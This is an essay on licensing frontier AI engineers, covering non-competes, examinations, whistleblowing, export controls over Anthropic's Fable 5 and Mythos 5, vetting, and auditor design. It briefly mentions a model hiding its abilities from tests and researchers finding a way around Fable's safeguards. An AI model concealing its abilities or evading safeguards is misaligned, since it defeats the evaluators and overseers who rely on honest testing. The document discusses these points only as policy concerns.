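In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that California's ban on non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Between 1975 and 1990 Silicon Valley added about 150,000 technology jobs, roughly three times as many as Route 128. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, while engineers in California could immediately take their know-how to a rival or a start-up, so ideas spread quickly between companies. Each company lost some of its secrets but also benefited from what it learned from the others.

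Gilson compared only two regions, which also differed in their universities, investors and dependence on the military. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) tested part of his explanation with survey data on college-educated men in the computer industry. Those in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40 percent more often than average, and computer workers elsewhere in California also changed employers often. Outside the computer industry, Californians changed employers no more often than other Americans. The law may therefore matter mainly where workers already want to change jobs.

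Michigan provides a better test. It had banned non-competes since 1905, but in 1985 the legislature passed an antitrust law that repealed the ban, apparently by accident. Companies hadn't campaigned for the repeal, so it is less likely that something else in their industries both caused it and affected how often people changed jobs.

Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) tracked inventors' moves between companies using patents, which name both the inventor and the employer. They compared mobility before and after 1985 in Michigan and in states that still didn't enforce non-competes, allowing for the car industry's troubles. Mobility in Michigan fell by about 8 percent relative to the other states, and by around 16 percent among inventors who specialised in a narrow field.

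Frontier engineers are specialists too, so the larger figure probably fits them better. But patent records omit people who change companies and never patent anything at the new one, and the frontier companies leave much of their best work unpatented.

In 2015 Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers. Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues (2022) found that these workers' mobility rose by 11 percent and the pay of new hires by 4 percent. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) studied every change in state non-compete law between 1991 and 2014, and found that when a state made non-competes easier to enforce, its inventors filed 16 to 19 percent fewer patents over the next ten years. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, since a company that can't retain its staff might patent things it would otherwise keep secret.

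Some evidence supports the employers. Evan Starr (2019) found that workers received about 14 percent more training from their employers in states with average enforcement of non-competes than they would in states with none. This fits Epstein's account of the guild master who won't teach an apprentice whom a rival can poach. Starr compared states and occupations rather than running an experiment, but his finding suggests that banning non-competes for licensed engineers could make companies a little slower to teach beginners.

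### Writing the examination

A licensing body needs realistic problems for its examination, and the best ones come from recent training runs. Most of its examiners would be current or recent employees of AI companies. An examiner from one company would see problems supplied by another, and thousands of candidates would then leave the examination remembering them.

Candidates' answers in a licensing exam could also leak trade secrets. A candidate asked how to rescue a failing training run may know that the best answer is a method only her employer uses. She must then either break her confidentiality agreement or lose marks by leaving the method out.

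The body could use only material at least two years old, remove the exact settings, and forbid examiners to use what they read. The law could also protect a candidate who reveals a secret in a confidential answer. The main drawback is that the examination would test old practice. This matters less for questions about security or honest testing, where practice changes more slowly than in training.

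### Agreeing on a standard of care

Sharma's malpractice rule holds an engineer to the customary practice of her profession. A surgeon can testify about custom because surgeons train in several hospitals and read the same journals. An expert on frontier AI may have worked at only one or two companies, and her contracts may forbid her to describe what those companies did. A court could therefore treat one company's habits as the custom of the profession.

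The licensing body could instead publish standards that specify what engineers must do without explaining how to build a good model. For example, a standard could require a new safety test after any later training that significantly changes the model. A company could follow it without revealing its training methods or data mixture.

Companies may fight even this much disclosure. California requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, and xAI said the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing*, 2026). In March 2026 a court declined to block the law while xAI's challenge continued. The judge criticized the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The ruling is encouraging for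 published standards, but it is an early decision on one state's law.

Engineers can satisfy a general standard on paper without following it in practice. Someone also has to decide which changes are "significant", and that depends on details the company keeps secret. The licensing body could collect confidential reports from the companies and publish examples with the names removed. Pilots in the United States have reported mistakes to NASA in this way since 1976. But there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a few companies training frontier models, so a reader who knows which two were finishing a large training run at the time could probably guess which one made the mistake.

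### Hearing a misconduct case

Suppose the head of a test team approves results from an out-of-date version of a model, and the licensing body charges her with misconduct. She says nobody told her the model had changed. The messages that could prove it are on the company's servers, and the company can call them secret. It may be especially keen to do so if they would embarrass a manager.

The body would need the power to demand the messages and hear the case in private. American courts already handle trade secrets like this, by sealing documents and limiting who may read them. Afterwards the body could publish a short decision that gives the rule she broke and the penalty, without the technical details. But outsiders then couldn't judge whether the panel had been fair, and other engineers would learn little from her mistake. Choosing the panel would also be difficult, because experts from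 rival companies would learn secrets and academics might not understand the evidence.

An accusation of theft is harder still for an engineer, who may also face criminal charges. At the hearing in September 2025, Li's lawyer worried that Li could incriminate himself by obeying the court's order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The judge let Li object to the parts that required him to hand over devices and answer questions. A lawyer at Beck Reed Riden later said Li had to choose between answering, which could help the criminal case against him, and staying silent, which xAI could use against him in the civil case.

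The Supreme Court held in 1967 that a state may not disbar a lawyer simply for refusing to incriminate himself, so an AI licensing body would probably need evidence beyond an engineer's silence. It could wait until the criminal case was over, but Ding's case took two and a half years from indictment to sentence. Suspending the engineer for that long would cut years from the career of someone who might be innocent, but without a suspension, someone guilty could keep working near the weights. It might be sensible to let the engineer work without access to weights or secret code, although that would rule out most frontier jobs.

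Many cases would start with a report from a colleague. Since 2016, federal trade secret law has protected people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do it only to report a suspected violation of law. This protection might not cover a complaint about a professional standard that isn't legally binding. If the licensing body were a private association, its staff might not count as government officials.

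A licensing law could close both gaps by naming the body as a lawful recipient. It should also protect the engineer's job. Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, claims that the company dismissed him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, just before he was due to present them to its leaders. The Spokesman-Review reported his suit, then new, in June 2026 (*Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*).

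Even a void contract term can keep people quiet. British law cancels any term that forbids certain disclosures in the public interest, but one DeepMind employee told a journalist that an unenforceable clause could still "intimidate people". The licensing body could address this by publishing a plain list of what engineers may report and to whom. Some people will misuse strong protection, perhaps by copying far more than they need and calling it evidence. A rule that lets people describe documents and leave the licensing body to collect them would reduce that risk, but it would also give a dishonest company some time to delete them.

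### Moving a licence to a new employer

If the law requires two years of supervised practice, an engineer who changes companies may have to prove what she did, but her old employer may regard the details as secret. It could also write her a vague reference because it doesn't want a rival to have her.

A logbook would help an engineer prove her experience. Each month, her supervisor could confirm the hours she worked and the type of task, such as managing a large training run or testing for dangerous abilities. The licensing body would keep the record so that the company couldn't withhold it later. Because the logbook would contain no settings or results, it couldn't show how good she was. Two engineers with 300 hours each on large runs would look the same even if one had ruined a run, so the licensing body would have to use the practical examination to tell them apart.

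The logbook would be of little use to an engineer bound by a one-year non-compete. American lawyers avoid this problem through a professional rule that forbids most agreements restricting where a lawyer may work after leaving a firm. A similar rule for AI engineers would let them take their licences to a new employer, but it would also give companies less reason to teach them. A compromise would let companies place departing engineers on fully paid leave for up to three months. By the estimate above, efficiency improves by about 30 percent in that time, so the company would get some protection without keeping the engineer out of the field for long.

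### Secrets that should stay secret

People who worry about dangerous models have good reasons to want more secrecy, though so far it has mostly looked like an obstacle. Suppose a company discovers a method that cuts training compute by a factor of ten. A model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would then take 10²⁴. If the method leaks, many more people can afford to train that model, and none of them would need ControlAI's licence. A licensing scheme that spread such methods through its examinations would help people train these models without a licence.

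Safety findings are different, since every company benefits from knowing that a certain test gives false reassurance. But some findings are also dangerous. An explanation of how a model hid its abilities could help testers at other companies, but it could also help someone train a model to pass the test. A company would be tempted to call a result too dangerous to share when it is only embarrassing.

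Someone outside the company should therefore decide, and the licensing body is a natural candidate. But it would hold the secrets of every frontier company, which would make it a better target for spies than any one of them. In 2016 hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and traded on company results that weren't yet public. The licensing body could reduce the danger by inspecting the most sensitive records at the companies and keeping no copies, though this would slow its investigations.

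### Would a profession open the walls?

Sharma argues that a profession can break down the "walled gardens" in which companies keep information about their AI systems. Engineers could discuss risks with professionals at other companies and look for solutions together. This is attractive because the same flaw may turn up in several companies' models while each team thinks only its own model has it.

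A licence wouldn't by itself free engineers to share what they know with other firms. Lawyers and doctors have a professional duty to keep other people's secrets. Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, members may not disclose an employer's confidential technical processes without consent. They must alert the proper authority if someone overrules them and endangers life or property, but they have no general permission to share technical information with a rival. If an AI profession copied that code, an engineer who disclosed confidential information could lose her licence as well as her job, which would further discourage sharing between firms.

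Employers would have even more control if a researcher held her licence through her employer, as American reactor operators do. She would think hard before reporting a skipped test if dismissal also meant losing her licence. Licensing the company itself also adds to this control, because a company that could lose its licence over a leak has good reason to watch its staff closely and tell them less.

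Sharma's claim is plausible only if the law licenses the engineer herself, voids most non-competes and lets her report danger despite her confidentiality agreement. The lawyers' rule on non-competes shows that a profession can overrule employers. But lawyers wrote that rule for a field with many thousands of firms, and it does each firm little harm. The first AI board would probably include many people from a handful of companies that could lose a lot from such a rule.

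Even with these protections, engineers would mostly pass information to the licensing body. Two engineers from different companies who discussed a failed experiment would usually still be breaking their contracts. To change that, the body would have to list the safety findings that engineers may share directly with each other, and update the list as new findings appeared.

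## Nationality rules and security vetting

The American government, like an employer, can stop an engineer from learning how a model works. It can do this based on nationality, under export laws that Congress wrote mainly for weapons and industrial technology. In June 2026 it barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's two newest models, and it fully lifted the ban 18 days later. No statute licensed AI engineers or AI companies at the time.

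### Exports that stay in the country

If a company reveals a controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, American law treats this as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

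Suppose a chip maker in Texas hires an engineer from China on a work visa. If sending its manufacturing process to China would require a licence, the company needs one before it shows her the process in Austin. If she later became a Canadian citizen, showing her the process would count as an export to Canada, which seldom requires a licence. Once she had an American green card, it would not count as an export at all, even though she would know the same things in each case.

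The employer has to get the licence. Since 2011, employers that sponsor foreigners for the main skilled-work visas have also had to state on the form whether the job needs an export licence.

Most of what an AI engineer reads is exempt because it is already public. The weights of a closed frontier model are the obvious thing to control. In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the control list if they were unpublished and had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but didn't formally rescind it until November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

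But the Commerce Department can restrict a technology that isn't on the list. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately subjects that company to a licence requirement, without public consultation. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the bureau has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

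### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing system. According to the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

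Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves American drugs. Section 3(c) of the order rules out such a system by disclaiming mandatory licensing.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

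At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before any export of either model, including a deemed export, to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This covered Anthropic's foreign employees, even at its American offices. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, and the Miami Herald reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

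Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process. It also said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws.

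Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. He exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and public access to Fable resumed the next day.

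Under the terms of Lutnick's letter, as listed in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic would look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and only approved American organisations would have Mythos 5. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. It had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99 percent of cases but also stopped a larger number of harmless requests.

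None of the reported terms limits which engineers Anthropic may employ. This suggests that the government cared much more about the safeguards than about staff nationality, and used a nationality rule because it was the quickest option available.

### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence for items that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for that worry, but knows of no earlier case in which officials used these grounds to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

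It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. A customer sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

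The department could reply that a foreign company can use the answers to distil its own model. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but showing a foreigner that version still doesn't count as a deemed export.

The legal case for nationality restrictions is stronger for staff than for customers. Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, and engineers who work with the weights plainly have access to them. An order limited to the weights would not affect customers and would be harder to challenge, but it would still keep foreign engineers from working on the model. He warns that it could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

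A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, compares the episode to a country with no drug regulator, where the government offers drug companies voluntary safety checks, then bans a drug indefinitely when a few patients end up in hospital. He concludes that, in practice, frontier companies now need "an explicit green light from the government". He also blames Anthropic for releasing the models without one during a bitter dispute with the administration. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March.

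Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that a licensing system might be necessary but calls this one arbitrary. The government had no agreed threshold for when a model was too dangerous, and it acted after customers had started using Fable.

The administration describes its action as a security measure. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (Freifeld and Shepardson (2026), *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the government had made its own assessment of the risk. He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments,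 which review licence applications, don't have to approve an "is informed" letter (S&P Global (2026)).

Officials may have been right to worry, but they haven't shown their evidence. Anthropic later tested its own and other companies' models and found that models much weaker than Fable could reproduce what the Amazon researchers had got from it. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it did publish it.

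The order was a security measure that also met the strict definition of a licence, though Lutnick gave no criteria that an application would have to meet. For 18 days Anthropic needed official permission to let most of the world use two models, and risked prosecution if it went ahead without it. The order also affected development, because foreign engineers couldn't lawfully work on the models.

Other companies face only the threat of a similar letter, but that may be enough to make them cooperate. Kessler told the committee that companies know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 after a government request, with no known order against it. Informal licensing of releases therefore seems to exist, at least for models with strong hacking abilities. A company can refuse to take part, but it may then receive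 a similar letter.

The Atlantic Council's main objection is that companies can't predict when officials will act. It wants the government to publish its criteria and put its evidence in writing before suspending a model, and it wants emergency orders to expire after 30 days. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* raises concerns about investment, because investors have assumed that businesses will adopt AI quickly. No published figures seem to show that they invested less because of the order.

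The effect on foreign customers is visible in the marketing of Sakana, a Japanese company that advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. American businesses were affected too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find out which foreign employees could reach a controlled model, including through automated tools that pass requests to it. A nationality rule for a few frontier models could therefore require checks at thousands of ordinary companies.

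### What has changed since June

The Commerce Department made its largest relevant change in November, with a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Holland & Knight explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Because the rule is based on the customer's headquarters, an individual engineer's nationality doesn't matter.

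The same rule removed the control on model weights. The published law on weights is therefore looser than it was in June, but the bureau can still send a company another letter. Several bills in Congress would replace this informal control with a fixed procedure, but none has passed.

### How many engineers a nationality rule would exclude

No frontier company publishes the share of its research staff who are foreign nationals. People usually cite instead a study by the think tank MacroPolo, which looked at researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2022. Among those in roughly the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States, so over 60 percent had taken it abroad.

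This is a poor measure of how many researchers would need an export licence. Many who came as students have since become permanent residents or citizens. The sample is four years old and includes universities, and frontier companies now publish much less of their work. An unverified list of 44 people on Meta's superintelligence team, which circulated in July 2025, gave China as the country of origin for half of them, but country of origin doesn't show a person's legal status either.

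As a rough illustration, suppose 240 of the imagined project's 400 people came from abroad. A nationality rule that admits only citizens and green card holders would exclude 60 of them if three-quarters have either status, and 180 if only a quarter do. The rule would most affect people from China and India, who often wait years for a green card because the law limits how many people born in each country can receive one each year.

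Losing the work of excluded staff would hurt the company more than paying their salaries. At an assumed $1 million a year each, paying 120 excluded people to do nothing would cost $10 million a month. But the company might lose the only person who understands a certain piece of software, and it would also lose safety testers and security staff.

Excluded people also take their knowledge with them. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the American government withdrew his security clearance because it suspected he was a communist. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. He might have gone home anyway, but most researchers in a similar position today seem to want to stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still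 at American institutions in 2025.

There is still a serious case for some restriction. China's government can put pressure on a researcher whose parents live there, however honest she is, and a thief needs to copy the weights only once. A blanket ban reduces that risk by excluding everyone who might face such pressure. Individual checks cost more per person but could let most of them keep working.

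### Checks on people who handle dangerous pathogens

American laboratories that keep anthrax, Ebola or other listed pathogens and toxins must register with the government, and everyone with access needs individual approval. Applicants give their fingerprints and personal details to the FBI, which checks criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The law excludes fugitives, people convicted of serious crimes, unlawful drug users and several other groups. It also excludes citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. Citizens of other countries, including China, can qualify. Approval lasts up to three years.

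For the most dangerous pathogens, the laboratory itself must also assess whether someone is suitable and keep watching for warning signs. This requirement was a response to the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, had sent them. He killed himself in 2008 before any trial, and some scientists still doubt the conclusion. Ivins was American, so a nationality rule would not have excluded him, but a panel of psychiatrists and other experts later found that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him if the army had known about it.

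Frontier AI could use a similar scheme. The government would vet everyone with access to the model weights, and companies could hire foreigners who passed. The scheme would need a list of jobs that give such access, which is easier to write than a definition of "AI engineer" because companies already have to decide who can copy the weights.

### Security clearances

A security clearance gives access to government secrets. An applicant lists her homes, jobs, foreign contacts and debts, and investigators may interview people who know her. Officials then judge her against 13 guidelines, including ones on allegiance, foreign influence, money problems and drinking. Non-citizens can get only limited access, and only in rare cases. In early 2025 a top-secret clearance took about eight months to get.

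Applicants for a security clearance need an agency or contractor to sponsor them. Clearances also cover only classified information, which usually doesn't include a private company's training methods. To require clearances for frontier work in general, Congress would probably have to pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even when private individuals produce it.

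An eight-month wait would be disruptive in a field where methods change so quickly. A citizens-only rule would also exclude permanent residents, whom export law does not restrict.

### Reported travel limits in China

China has reportedly tried to keep its AI researchers from going abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. They feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that US authorities might detain an executive to use in negotiations. Other reports claimed that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources, and China has published no general travel ban for AI researchers.

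American nationality rules keep certain people from gaining knowledge, while a travel limit keeps people who already have it from taking it elsewhere. Both have an aim similar to that of Venice's restrictions on its glassmakers. Neither is a test of whether an engineer is good at her job.

### Loyalty and competence

Vetting assesses whether someone is likely to steal a model, sabotage it or give in to pressure from a foreign state, while a professional licence depends on whether they know how to do the work and have kept to the profession's rules. Better vetting would not have helped in the imagined release that went wrong, because everyone who contributed to it could have held a top-secret clearance.

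Linwei Ding, who stole files from Google, knew enough to work on its computing systems and would probably have passed a technical examination. A background check when Google hired him in 2019 might also have found nothing, since prosecutors dated his first uploads to 2022. Limits on copying files would have been more useful than either test.

The pathogen rules treat security vetting and competence separately. The FBI checks each person's background. The laboratory must make sure that everyone with access has suitable education, training or experience, but they don't have to pass a national examination.

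If Congress required both an examination and a security check for frontier AI engineers, it would have good reason to keep the two decisions separate. A candidate who fails an examination can see her marks, study and try again, but one who fails a security check may never see the evidence. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1988, American courts have also largely declined to review the merits of clearance decisions. If one official made both decisions in secret, an engineer who had annoyed her company or the government could lose her career without learning whether she had failed the examination or the security check.

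## Who would run the licensing body, and what the law allows

An engineer who fails the licensing examination has some reason to distrust the result if the examiners work for companies that gain from having fewer rivals.

The existing proposals give the job to different kinds of body. ControlAI wants a government agency, while Sharma wants a profession that mostly governs itself. In the nuclear industry, companies inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that private certifiers compete for companies' business under government supervision.

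| Design | Who writes the standard | Who pays | Who can be expelled | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Officials, after public consultation | Taxpayers, or licence holders through fees | A company or an engineer, after a hearing | Too few experts, slow rules, political pressure |
| Self-governing profession | A board made up mostly of practitioners | Members, through fees | An engineer | The board is lenient with colleagues and strict with newcomers |
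| Industry peer body | The body's staff and its member companies | Member companies | A company, at least in theory | Members protect each other and outsiders can't see the results |
| Private certifiers | Each certifier, within limits the state sets | The companies they certify | A company by its certifier, and a certifier by the state | Companies choose the easiest certifier |

### Whether a government agency could do it

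A government agency answers to voters, at least indirectly, and gains nothing from keeping companies out. But in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues doubted that the American government was ready to license AI. Someone would have to decide which agency was in charge and keep its authority from spreading to ordinary software. The agency would also need agreed ways to measure whether a model was trustworthy, which researchers didn't have.

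Guha and colleagues also pointed out that the goals people set for AI rules often conflict. For example, a company that publishes its model's weights lets outsiders look for faults but also lets them remove the safeguards. The researchers preferred to start with steps that would teach officials more about AI, such as mandatory accident reports.

Some of this has since happened. California and New York now require incident reports, and Britain's AI Security Institute has hired researchers from leading companies to test models. A government can evidently recruit some experts, though the British institute has no power to grant or refuse licences.

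Ball is more worried about speed. He estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by around 400 percent a year, while an American agency usually has to publish a draft rule, collect comments and answer them before the rule takes effect. Mark and Scher share this concern in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), though they think government approval of AI models is sound policy. Congress could let the agency issue urgent rules first and take comments afterwards, but companies would then get less warning.

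### Nuclear companies that inspect each other

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff on loan from other companies. It grades the plant from 1 to 5, and the industry's chief executives learn the grades at a private meeting. A bad grade also costs money, because the companies' shared insurer takes the grades into account.

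Peer pressure hasn't always been enough. INPO had complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its owner changed little until the NRC, the nuclear regulator, shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that the company's recovery plans were inadequate, and the two top executives left in 1988. Joseph Rees, who describes the case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought INPO had made plants safer, partly because the NRC backed it.

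In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. Neither the industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), nor the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had caught the damage in time. Outsiders can't easily judge INPO's inspections, because it keeps its reports confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that the NRC could withhold the copies that INPO had given it voluntarily.

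AI companies have a similar motive to watch each other, since a disaster at one would probably hurt them all. But in 1979 most nuclear plants belonged to regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by showing other companies how they worked. An Anthropic engineer who inspected OpenAI would see a direct competitor's methods. Ball also notes that AI companies may break antitrust law if they share safety information without an intermediary. A peer body for AI would also lack a regulator like the NRC behind it, because no American agency has clear authority to shut down a badly run AI project.

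### Certifiers that compete for business

Ball's certifiers would check that a company meets a higher standard of care than usual. Taking part would be voluntary, so this is certification rather than licensing. Certified companies would be protected from tort claims (civil suits for damages) when customers misuse their models. Ball wants several certifiers so that they can try different standards and methods of checking.

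An early draft of California's SB 813 had a similar design. The bill came from Fathom, according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper. Under the draft, the state attorney general would have approved private bodies for three years at a time, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These bodies would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could prove otherwise.

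A certifier that depends on the companies it certifies for income may be lenient with them. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. The official inquiry reported that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 eventually lost that rating. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to compete for business. The state could also withdraw a lax certifier's authority, but officials would first have to detect the problem.

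An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested another remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a factory, and that the factories cut their pollution.

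A licensing law could assign AI auditors in the same way. Their work would be harder to repeat, because two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas a chimney's emissions are fairly easy to measure again.

The protection from lawsuits also has a drawback. If someone used a certified model to defraud pensioners, the pensioners couldn't recover their money from its developer. Victims of the largest disasters would give up less than it seems, because no company could pay the damages anyway.

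### How medical boards discipline doctors

Sharma takes medicine as the model. California's medical board has eight doctors and seven members of the public. It receives roughly 10,000 complaints a year and disciplines a few hundred doctors. Staff first discard complaints outside the board's authority. If a remaining complaint is about treatment, a doctor in the same field usually reviews the records. The board then drops the case, agrees a penalty with the accused doctor or takes the case to a hearing.

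The consumer group Public Citizen found that American medical boards imposed about 900 serious penalties a year, such as suspending or revoking a licence, between 2019 and 2021. The country has about a million doctors. Michigan imposed 1.74 a year for every 1,000 doctors, seven times Nevada's rate of 0.24. Doctors' conduct is very unlikely to differ that much between the two states, so most of the difference probably comes from the boards.

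In an earlier report, Public Citizen found that 8,633 doctors had five or more malpractice payments on record since 1990, and that about three-quarters of them had never faced action from a board. Some probably worked in risky fields such as brain surgery, where good doctors also get sued, but this is very unlikely to explain all of them.

If eight frontier companies employed 400 licensed people each, the average medical rate would produce about three serious penalties a year, and Nevada's rate would produce fewer than one. Nobody could tell from such small numbers whether engineers were behaving well or just not reporting each other. The board's members would probably also know many of the people they had to judge.

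### The experts who would write the rules

Writing a good rule for training runs takes recent experience with large ones. Most people with that experience work for a handful of companies, own shares in one, or may want a job at one later. Those companies gain if the rules keep others out. Even an honest expert can write a rule that does this. For example, an engineer may believe that her employer's expensive testing procedure is the least anyone should accept, although a start-up with 30 staff could never afford it. Guild masters had a similar conflict of interest when they judged a newcomer's masterpiece.

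In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in AI as Normal Technology that the lobbying for licences could itself be seen as regulatory capture. They expected licensed companies to gain even more influence and to dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that concentration could make AI more dangerous. If thousands of products use the same model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, one person may get the same rejection everywhere. A few companies would also decide what chatbots may say, and might influence users' opinions. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have a varied group of academics, companies and non-profits build and evaluate leading models.

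The argument about shared flaws is good, but it applies to any concentrated market, licensed or not. It counts against licensing only if licensing makes the market more concentrated.

Supporters of licensing can answer part of the capture argument by proposing to put outsiders on the board, as Sharma does. Lay members can ask why a rule is necessary, but they may not be able to tell whether the answer is true. Academics, retired engineers and government testers would be better at judging that, provided they don't depend on the companies for research money or their next job.

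The law can also exempt small developers, as New York does. This protects a start-up while it is small, but the start-up then has to pay the full cost of compliance just as it becomes a serious rival. A small company can still build something dangerous, particularly if it copies abilities from a larger model.

Supporters also point out that few companies can afford to build frontier models anyway. But as training gets cheaper, a licence could keep newcomers out years after they could afford to enter.

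### Approving the auditors and leaving the engineers alone

In 2026 Illinois and California both passed laws on the people who check AI companies, but neither state licenses the companies' engineers. Illinois was the first to require independent audits of frontier developers, under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

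That law is SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From January 2028 it requires a yearly audit of any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has over $500 million in annual revenue. The developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and limit the notes the auditor takes. The developer then publishes the report with redactions.

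The audit checks whether the company has met the Act's requirements, which include following its own published safety plan. If the plan sets a low standard, a company could pass by following it.

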